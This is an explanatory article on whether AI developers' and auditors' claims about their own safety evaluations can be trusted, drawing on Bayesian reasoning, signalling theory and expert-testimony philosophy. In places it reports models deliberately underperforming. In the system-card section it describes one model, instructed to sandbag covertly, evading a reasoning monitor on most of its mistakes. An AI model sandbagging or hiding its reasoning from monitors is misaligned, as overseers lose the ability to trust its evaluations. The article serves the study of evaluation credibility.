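# Claims by AI developers and auditors that their own safety evaluations can be trusted

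## What is a credibility claim about a safety evaluation?

A credibility claim is a statement in which an organisation vouches for its own safety evaluations or the people who make them. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publish some of the results. A growing number of outside groups run tests too, usually with the developer's permission. Hardly anyone who reads the results can repeat the tests, so developers and outside groups also say that the tests were thorough, that the testers are experts, and that nobody pressured them.

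### What developers test and what they publish

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold, in order to judge the risk the model poses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and a high score may lead the developer to make the model decline such tasks for the general public. Other tests look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. In red-teaming, testers try to get round the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. A single question often isn't enough because, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may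 respond properly at first and then give harmful information once a user has gradually changed the context.

Developers report these results in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. The tests usually follow from a company safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a standing policy on which dangers the company looks for and how it responds to them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such frameworks typically have two stages. Internal teams first assess what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement either stage.

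A reader who wants to check a number in a system card may not have access to the model, because developers run some models only inside the company and give others, with fewer guardrails, only to certain customers. The test questions may also be secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Government evaluators do something similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relays a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. This prevents misuse and keeps test material out of the training data for later models. Even with access to both the model and the questions, a reader might misinterpret the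 answers, since a capable model may deliberately perform badly on a test.

These are good reasons for secrecy. The trouble is that the same secrecy would also cover a bad result that somebody had toned down or left out, and Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely lets a reader tell. (Several of them work for evaluation groups, which stand to gain from more outside checking. The point holds regardless.)

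### Who tests, who pays and who relies on the result

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes the five roles in ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard for checking things other than financial accounts. They include the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the check, and the practitioner who carries out the check. One organisation can hold more than one role, and developers tend to hold most of them for AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what is made public and how people interpret it. The public, customers, insurers and legislators rely on the result but mostly have no say in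 the terms of the check.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, place evaluations on a spectrum of independence:

- First-party evaluation is the developer's own, done in-house.
- Second-party, or contracted, evaluation is outside work under an agreement with the developer.
- Third-party evaluation in the strict sense is work that the developer did not commission. Longpre and colleagues give the example of an outside team that tested LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates for bias by race and gender.

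Developers, journalists and many evaluators use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the company, including groups that work under a contract with it. Some of these groups accept access to unreleased models but no fee. Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat paid and unpaid arrangements separately, though they argue that the developer controls the terms in both. A third party in the strict sense isn't bound by those terms, but it usually has access only to the public product. The people who know most about a model also have the strongest reasons to speak well of it, and people without such reasons often know too little about it.

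Testing a model is also different from auditing a company. A model test covers one version under the conditions of the test, and Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators reassess whenever the developer deploys an updated version. An audit systematically checks an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to have access to non-public information and to examine security against theft, the use of models inside the company and the way managers make safety decisions. They grade such audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. A model can pass every behavioural test while the company guards it so poorly that a criminal could steal it. A favourable model test is therefore no evidence that the developer as a whole is careful, although a press release can easily give that impression.

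### From in-house tests to outside evaluators

Statements from before 2025 describe a field with few outside evaluators. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (December 2023) called it a "troubling norm" that companies found it acceptable to evaluate their own models, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely commissioned independent audits. Anthropic had recently tried one with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testers kept most of their approach from the company to stay impartial. After seeing the results, Anthropic concluded that sharing more information beforehand would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour.

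In March 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones, but that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. That autumn Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records her remark. It also includes an account by OpenAI's Lama Ahmad of the three kinds of outside work the company then used: recruited red-teamers, specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and research that OpenAI funded or joined. OpenAI was involved in all three, so none was strictly third-party.

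By January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. The larger change came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with its first four on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Kumari found that month that much of the testing was still done inside the companies.

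### Five kinds of credibility claim

As more outsiders take part in safety evaluations, more organisations ask to be trusted, and they give different reasons. It helps to sort their claims by what would show them to be true or false.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker asserts | Records that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | It is a certain sort of body: a nonprofit, a third party, a government institute | Registration, accounts, lists of funders, staff histories |
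| Competence | Its people or methods are good enough for the job | Earlier evaluations compared with how the models later behaved; repeat tests by other teams |
| Process | It worked under rules that protect its judgment | The contract, a dated test plan, drafts from before and after the developer's review |
| Access | It saw enough to judge | Dates, model versions, system logs, lists of documents and interviews |
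| Results | The finding is right | Transcripts, scoring rules, a rerun on the same model, later incidents |

**Role.** METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) describes itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. *AI Evaluator Forum*, a launch notice from the nonprofit Transluce, describes the forum's members as "leading independent AI evaluation organizations working in the public interest". Readers can check nonprofit status in a public register within minutes, but checking independence takes more research. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member had been a founding advisor at Transluce and that the head of Guidelight, another evaluation group, had once been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Those ties count against a broad reading of "independent", but they don't show that any finding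 was wrong.

Some credibility claims are about the evaluator's competence. When the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a commercial firm, as an outside tester, Scale's research director said that the firm's evaluations "set the standard" (Scale AI, *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI*). Only a record of evaluations that later events confirmed could establish that. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* relies on reputation instead, arguing that Forum AI's experts are less likely to give in to pressure because they have well-known names to protect. This argument has some merit, but experts risk their reputations only if their mistakes become public, and confidentiality in this field often keeps mistakes hidden.

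**Process.** According to NPR, METR told readers of one report that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and that it has autonomy over its research methods. Accounts and contracts could confirm this. But an accurate process record can still mislead. AEF-1, the forum's standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, includes a question on whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No". This was correct, but one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which the question did not cover. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) draws attention to the case and links to METR's own disclosures about it.

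**Access.** Ahmad, now OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said of the November agreements that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale. She said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Both sides may have their facts right, since "deep" has no agreed measure, and it is easier to hold a company to a number. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release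 but gave it four. According to SecureBio, AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

**Results.** Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. This is a claim about how models behave, and other researchers could test it on transcripts, with new experiments or against later incidents. Mallen warned that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about behavior outside the test settings.

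The table lists the kinds of claim roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Anyone can look up a charity's registration, but checking a result may require the model, the test questions and a team of specialists. The easiest claims to check are also the least useful, since an organization's role is the weakest evidence that a particular finding is right. Real announcements mix these kinds of claim, and a reader who has confirmed an easy one, such as nonprofit status, may feel that the rest have been confirmed too.

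### Independence in fact and in appearance

These claims often use the word "independent", and accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An evaluator is independent in fact if it judges without bias, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would lead an informed observer to doubt this. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic may have been perfectly fair, but outsiders can't observe that. The job talks, which anyone can see, are enough to damage independence in appearance.

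Payment is the most obvious tie, though evaluators can have others. Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff are to work as evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with another part of the company to promote its tools to corporate customers. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either firm's press release. METR acknowledged a subtler reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, which is that it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. A developer's control over an assessment can also raise doubts about its independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the word "independent" because OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which employees they meet.

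*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that credible evaluation requires "visible independence" from the developer, so a company cannot credibly evaluate its own products however good its methods are. This is a defensible rule about whom the public has reason to believe, but it is not a reliable guide to who is right. A developer's own team, with months of access and the full training record, may have run the better test, and a scrupulous outsider with four days may have missed the problem. How much weight a reader should give an evaluator's status depends on how much more often evaluators with that status produce sound findings than those without it, and that would have to be measured.

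## Does an evaluator's role or status count as evidence?

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, shows how much an evaluator's status should count. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 75% to odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

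The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's belief in the claim. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that, whatever the reader believed beforehand, one piece of evidence is more favourable than another if and only if its likelihood ratio is higher. People who disagree about whether to trust an evaluator can therefore still agree on which evidence about it is stronger.

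### What the word "independent" is worth

Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be independent or dependent, and that 95% of independent evaluators and 90% of dependent ones call themselves independent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so hearing the evaluator call itself independent raises the reader's belief only from 50% to about 51%. The claim may be true, but it is weak evidence because dependent evaluators make it almost as often.

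Suppose also that 30% of independent evaluators would publish a finding that hurts a client, and only 5% of dependent ones would. The ratio is now 6, so a reader who sees such a publication should go from 50% to about 86% confident that the evaluator is independent. A reader who finds no such publication should only drop to about 42%, because most independent evaluators in the example never publish one. If just one evaluator in ten were independent, the same publication would raise the reader's confidence from 10% to 40%, which still leaves dependence more likely.

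*Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophical paper on which experts a layperson should trust, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, with figures not far from the invented ones. Of the studies that nonprofits sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly pay for studies of their more promising drugs.

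### What a pass is worth

Most readers care about the evaluator only because they want to know whether the AI system is safe. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a system is safe before an audit, and the auditor passes 95% of safe systems. How much a pass should raise the reader's confidence then depends on the share of unsafe systems the auditor also passes.

| Auditor | Safe systems it passes | Unsafe systems it passes | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a fail |
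|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 20% | about 92% | about 13% |
| Lenient | 95% | 80% | about 73% | about 37% |

The prior odds are 7 to 3. The strict auditor's pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1. The lenient auditor's pass has a ratio of less than 1.2, so it raises the probability by three percentage points, even if the two certificates are worded identically.

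Often the reader doesn't know which kind of auditor issued the certificate. Suppose that independent auditors are the strict ones and dependent auditors the lenient ones, and that the reader puts even odds on each. A pass then raises the belief in safety from 70% to about 82%. If the auditor adds that it is independent, the answer is still about 82%, because the word hardly changes the odds that the auditor is strict. If the reader instead learns that the auditor once published a finding that hurt a client, the answer is about 89%. (All this assumes that the reader would have heard about a fail. A developer that tries several auditors and publishes only the kindest verdict makes every pass worth less.)

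### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't verify it. "We are independent" comes close to this, although laws against deceptive statements may penalize an evaluator who says it falsely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one of two extremes that theorists have mostly studied. At the other extreme, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

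Cheap talk can still inform. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

A small worked case shows how coarse the report can get. Let a model's danger be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants to be exactly as cautious as the danger warrants, while the developer, who knows the danger, wants the public to be 10 points less cautious than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the miss. Exact figures can't survive here, because if the public believed them the developer would shade them down. The most that survives is a vocabulary of two messages:

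- "Low risk" covers every danger from 0 to 70, and the public responds with the average, a caution of 35.
- "High risk" covers everything from 70 to 100, and the public responds with 85.

A developer whose model has a danger of exactly 70 would like a caution of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 70 it prefers "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so both messages are honest. But the public can't tell from "low risk" whether the danger is 5 or 65. If the developer wanted 25 points less caution instead of 10, even these two messages would stop being credible, and the public would learn nothing.

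The course notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes: there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if sender and receiver want the same thing, but talk conveys no information if they want exactly opposite things. Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much risk would justify delaying a profitable release. So a reader should expect a developer's statements to be partly informative, and should trust them most when the developer has little to lose by telling the truth.

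### Signals that cost more to fake

A message is stronger evidence of a quality if speakers who lack that quality would find it harder to send. The standard example, which Milgrom summarises, is Michael Spence's account of higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. It works because talented workers get more education than others do. If education were equally hard for everyone, however hard it was, employers could learn nothing about talent from a degree. By the same logic, a 200-page evaluation report with a long list of authors may show only that the evaluator had the money to produce it, since a dependent evaluator with the same budget could write one too.

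A warranty can be better evidence of quality than a seller's word. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't easily check this, partly because "best" is so vague. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss makes a more credible claim, because a lawyer who expected to lose would expect to earn little under those terms. In Grossman's model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them, so even a monopolist offers a full one. The model requires an event that both sides can observe afterwards, such as a breakdown, and whose probability depends only on the seller's quality.

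Some safety claims fit these conditions fairly well. An evaluator could stake its fee on nobody defeating a certain safeguard within six months, because outsiders can demonstrate a break. Claims about the worst dangers fit badly. Terrorists might never use a model that could help them, so years without a disaster don't show that the evaluator was right. If a disaster did happen, the damage could exceed everything the evaluator owns, so a small nonprofit that promised to cover a trillion dollars of harm would be risking only the assets it has.

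Reputation works like an unwritten warranty. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) starts from an older model by Klein and Leffler, in which sellers expect future prices above their costs and keep quality high so as not to lose those profits. For the same incentive to work on evaluators, bad work must eventually come to light, and the people who control future work must be willing to punish it. The second condition may not hold if developers choose the evaluators, because an evaluator then has to protect its reputation among developers, who may want discretion or speed.

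### What silence reveals

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom both argued that buyers should infer the worst from a seller's silence. In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the statement, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

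If the argument holds for AI, readers should treat any missing safety result as a bad one. If a developer publishes its model's results on hacking tests but not on biology tests, readers should assume that the biology results were terrible. The developer would foresee this and publish them, so no disclosure law would be necessary.

This argument depends on the reader knowing that there is something to disclose. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a developer that reports no biology test might not have run one, so a developer with a terrible result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. The argument also fails when developers have other reasons for secrecy. Grossman limited it to facts that are easy to communicate and verify. Dangerous-capability tests are neither, since publishing the details could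 help a criminal, so a developer might stay silent about them whether the result was good or bad.

Even a developer that publishes many results can mislead readers by choosing which ones to publish. Milgrom analysed a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only some of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that no missing result is better than the worst one reported, but must know how many results there were to correct for the selection. Suppose a safeguard's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 on each run. Its average is 50, but the best of 20 runs will average about 95, and a reader who sees only "95" can't tell a superb safeguard from a mediocre one tested 20 times. A dated test plan, published before testing starts, would largely solve this problem because readers could see which results were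 missing.

The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold information. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the senders' expectations about them were accurate on average. Readers of safety reports rarely get such feedback because they seldom learn what a developer left out.

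Silence sometimes comes from the best performers instead of the worst. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites findings that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't display their hygiene grades. Mid-ranked schools disclose the most. Presumably everyone already thinks well of the top schools, so they have little to gain from disclosing. A famous evaluator might skip a declaration of independence for the same reason, and readers would be wrong to mark it down for that.

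In theory, penalties for concealment can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of detection go up, probably because buyers who expect compensation for hidden bad news will pay more for an asset when the seller stays silent. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, where many of the people at risk have bought nothing and would have no claim to a refund. Penalties should still affect how readers interpret silence. Readers who believe the law forces developers to disclose bad news will take silence as good news, which benefits a developer willing to risk the penalty.

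### Statements against interest

People usually believe an admission more readily than a boast. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a second-hand report of what someone said out of court. But when the speaker isn't available to testify, courts make an exception for some statements that were so strongly against the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

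Bayes' rule explains why this makes sense. In the table above, a fail from the lenient auditor lowered the belief in safety only to 37%, because that auditor failed safe systems as often as the strict one did. But an auditor who favours the developer would probably fail very few safe systems. If it failed 1% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, its fail would lower the belief to about 10%, slightly below the strict auditor's result. So a reader can reasonably give little weight to a friendly auditor's praise and take its criticism very seriously. Goldman's own rule supports discounting the praise. He holds that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers badly.

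It is hard to know where the speaker's interest lies. A company that announces that its model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers admits to a danger, but it also advertises the model's power to customers and investors. It may also hope for regulation that would burden smaller rivals more. An outside evaluator that reports frightening behaviour embarrasses the developer, but also strengthens the case for hiring evaluators. Such statements go against one of the speaker's interests and serve another, and the likelihood ratio depends on which interest is stronger.

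A developer that wanted to hide a major fault could list several minor ones in its system card to look candid. Minor admissions are therefore decent evidence that the minor faults exist but poor evidence that there are no worse ones. An admission made only after a leak or under a legal duty is even weaker evidence of the speaker's general honesty. A developer can also admit a problem in good faith and still be wrong about how serious it is.

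### Which experts should a layperson believe?

Goldman's paper concerns a layperson, whom he calls a novice, faced with two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field that are firm enough to decide between them. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
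- what third parties think of their expertise, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has more expertise. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. For the same reason, an evaluator's written reply to a specific criticism is better evidence for an outsider than how the evaluator comes across in an interview.

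A second expert's agreement can add a lot of evidence or none. In the earlier example, one strict auditor's pass brought the belief in safety to 92%. A pass from a second strict auditor that ran its own tests, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would bring it to about 98%. If the second auditor merely read the first's report and endorsed it, the belief should stay at 92%. Goldman proves that even if the second expert agrees with the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, its agreement adds nothing as long as it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right. Three outside groups that endorse a model after analysing the same transcripts, which the developer chose, may be close to this situation.

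Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement by other experts, since they depend on the people who award them. A novice can find out about an expert's interests relatively easily. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its evidence to attract funding, because consulting more people from the field won't reveal it. AI evaluation could have such a bias, since everyone who does it for a living benefits from the belief that such tests can establish safety.

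The best evidence may be the track record. Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's past answers because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must have some knowledge that the novice lacks. An evaluator's forecast that users will get round a certain filter within a month also becomes easy to check. A verdict that a model won't cause a catastrophe takes much longer to check and may come out right by luck, so evaluators have to build a record on smaller questions, and readers have to hope that the skill transfers.

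The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied everyday reasoning, proposed six critical questions to ask about an expert's opinion. In his view, the opinion creates a presumption in favour of a claim, but that presumption lapses if someone asks a good critical question and gets no adequate answer.

| Walton's question | Applied to a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Has the team tested similar models, and how did those models behave afterwards? |
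| Is the claim in the source's own field? | A team that is good at testing for hacking may know little biology. |
| What exactly did the source assert? | Did it conclude that the model is safe, or that it found no problem in a week? |
| Is the source trustworthy? | Who pays it, who can edit its report, and has it been candid before? |
| Do other experts agree? | Did they run their own tests or read the same summary? |
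| What evidence is the assertion based on? | Are there transcripts and scoring rules that another team could examine? |

Goldman's list is better for choosing between rival experts, and Walton's for examining a single one. Walton's third question, about what the expert actually asserted, takes no expertise to answer. It is particularly useful in this field because much of the difference between a cautious technical report and a confident press release is in what they assert.

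### Judging the source or judging the argument

The philosopher Mark Battersby thinks the old advice to ignore who is speaking and examine the claim is hopeless now. He attributes a version of it to John Locke, and thinks it served people well when priests claimed authority over knowledge. People can't check most of the claims they depend on, and they know even their own date of birth from parents or a certificate. Readers of a safety evaluation are in a worse position than most, because they may lack the model and the test questions as well as the training, and would have almost nothing to judge it by if they ignored its source.

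Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, an expert's say-so is weak support for any claim. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople are unlikely to settle a technical dispute themselves, because experts are better trained, but is also pessimistic about Goldman's alternative of judging the experts.

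Mizrahi's objection applies more to an evaluator's judgments about risk than to its measurements. A competent technician can correctly measure that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks without having good judgment about the future. Concluding from this that the model poses an acceptable risk requires the kind of judgment under uncertainty that Mizrahi has in mind. A reader could reasonably rely on an evaluator's measurements but give its authority less weight on whether the risk is acceptable.

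Ignoring the source is sound advice when the reader has all the evidence. If another team can rerun a test on the same model and gets the same result, it no longer matters whether the first team worked for a charity or the developer. Dismissing the result because the first team was biased would be a fallacy. When the reader has only the conclusion, the source's reliability is a large part of the evidence, so ignoring it would be irrational. The harder case is a report with real evidence that somebody selected. Even if every transcript is genuine and every argument valid, a reader who judges only what is on the page would mistake selected results for typical ones. To correct for omissions, the reader has to ask who chose the material and what they wanted it to show.

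### When a role carries information

An evaluator's role is useful evidence when it affects what the evaluator stands to lose or how the evaluator is chosen. Liability is the clearest case, because an auditor who can lose money over a careless pass has a reason to be less lenient, so a pass should mean more. But an auditor who fears lawsuits may also start to fail safe systems. Suppose liability made the lenient auditor from the earlier example pass only 20% of unsafe systems, but also only 70% of safe ones. A pass would then raise the belief that a system is safe from 70% to about 89%, compared with 73% in the earlier example. A fail would lower it only to about 47%, because the auditor would fail many safe systems out of caution.

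Concern for its reputation makes an evaluator careful only if its mistakes might be discovered, and a small chance of discovery may not be enough. If an evaluator stands to lose $10 million of future work when a lenient report is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 1%, its expected loss from writing one is $100,000. A single grateful client could easily be worth more than that. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $3 million.

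Who selects the evaluator matters because a developer can choose a lenient one, even without admitting it to itself. If a regulator or a lottery makes the choice, the evaluator's appointment no longer depends on pleasing the developer. A selector that chooses evaluators for their past accuracy also provides some evidence of their reliability, much as Goldman's third parties do when they vouch for an expert. But a government that wants its national AI industry to flourish may also prefer lenient evaluators, so taking the choice away from the developer only partly solves the problem.

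Many roles don't change the stakes or the selection. "Third party" may mean only that the evaluator is a separate organisation. A nonprofit can't pay out profits to owners, but it can still depend on a single donor or on one developer's goodwill for access to models. "Safety-focused" describes a motive, and a company with different motives can easily use the same phrase. Holding back a profitable model because of a bad test result is harder to copy, since a company that cared less about safety would be giving up the same revenue for something it valued less.

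## How do AI developers vouch for their own evaluations?

A developer's assurance that its own tests can be trusted is weak evidence, but the reasons it gives may be persuasive. Developers give these reasons in system cards, which are easiest to understand as arguments from test results to a verdict such as "High capability" or "very low risk". At each step of the argument, a reader can ask whether outsiders could check it or must take the company's word for it.

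### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* with the model on 3 September 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI can't test that directly, so it assumes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It gives the model four sets of questions about such skills and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" from human experts. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes.

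| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | 80%, the experts' consensus score | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

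Three of the four adjusted scores are above the threshold, so OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution. Only two of the raw scores are above it, so the adjustment makes the verdict stricter. OpenAI prints both sets of scores, which lets readers redo this step. The virologists' scores are in a preprint by SecureBio, which supplied the questions, but OpenAI keeps the tacit-knowledge questions unpublished, so readers can't inspect them.

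The thresholds matter more when a model falls below them, because the developer then does less. In biology, a model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without human intervention. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level, including 0.528 against 0.600 at predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully, and 0.40 against 0.60 at predicting how mutations change a human protein. OpenAI admits that setting the thresholds for the three newest tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, whom it doesn't name, and it doesn't explain why danger would begin at 0.60 and not at 0.40. The data behind these three tests are also unpublished, so readers can confirm little more than that the reported scores are below the thresholds.

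OpenAI was also replacing two of its older Critical tests at the time. It reported the old tests one last time, and Astra was below those thresholds too, which is evidence against any suspicion that OpenAI had dropped tests Astra would fail. Oddly, Astra scored 0.0% at picking out proteins that bind to a target, whereas its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. OpenAI found that a label in the test environment had given some interim versions of the model a hint about the answers, and cited this as one reason for retiring the test.

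A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. Astra was following instructions rather than choosing to underperform, but the result still weakens every verdict in the card that depends on a low score. One such verdict is that Astra isn't High in AI self-improvement, meaning work that speeds up AI research. Astra solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which OpenAI says is below its threshold, but the text doesn't state what the threshold is.

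In cybersecurity, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion and classed Astra as Critical, seven months after it first deployed a model that it treated as High in that area. The main evidence is a set of demonstrations in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that turned out to lack some security protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours. OpenAI withholds the product names because the flaws may still be unpatched, but it has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who could therefore contradict its account. Irregular, an outside contractor, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and those results alone would have suggested a less severe classification.

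The card then has to explain why a model rated "Critical" is safe enough to release. OpenAI describes its safeguards at length, but calls this a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that might help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group received the internal report and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The card includes many of the measurements, but not the results OpenAI required to consider the safeguards sufficient.

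### Risk by comparison

Anthropic often bases its risk assessment of a new model on its assessment of an earlier one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, cites Anthropic's earlier judgment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk", meaning very low risk from the model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic reasons that the risk from Opus 5 should also be very low, because Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

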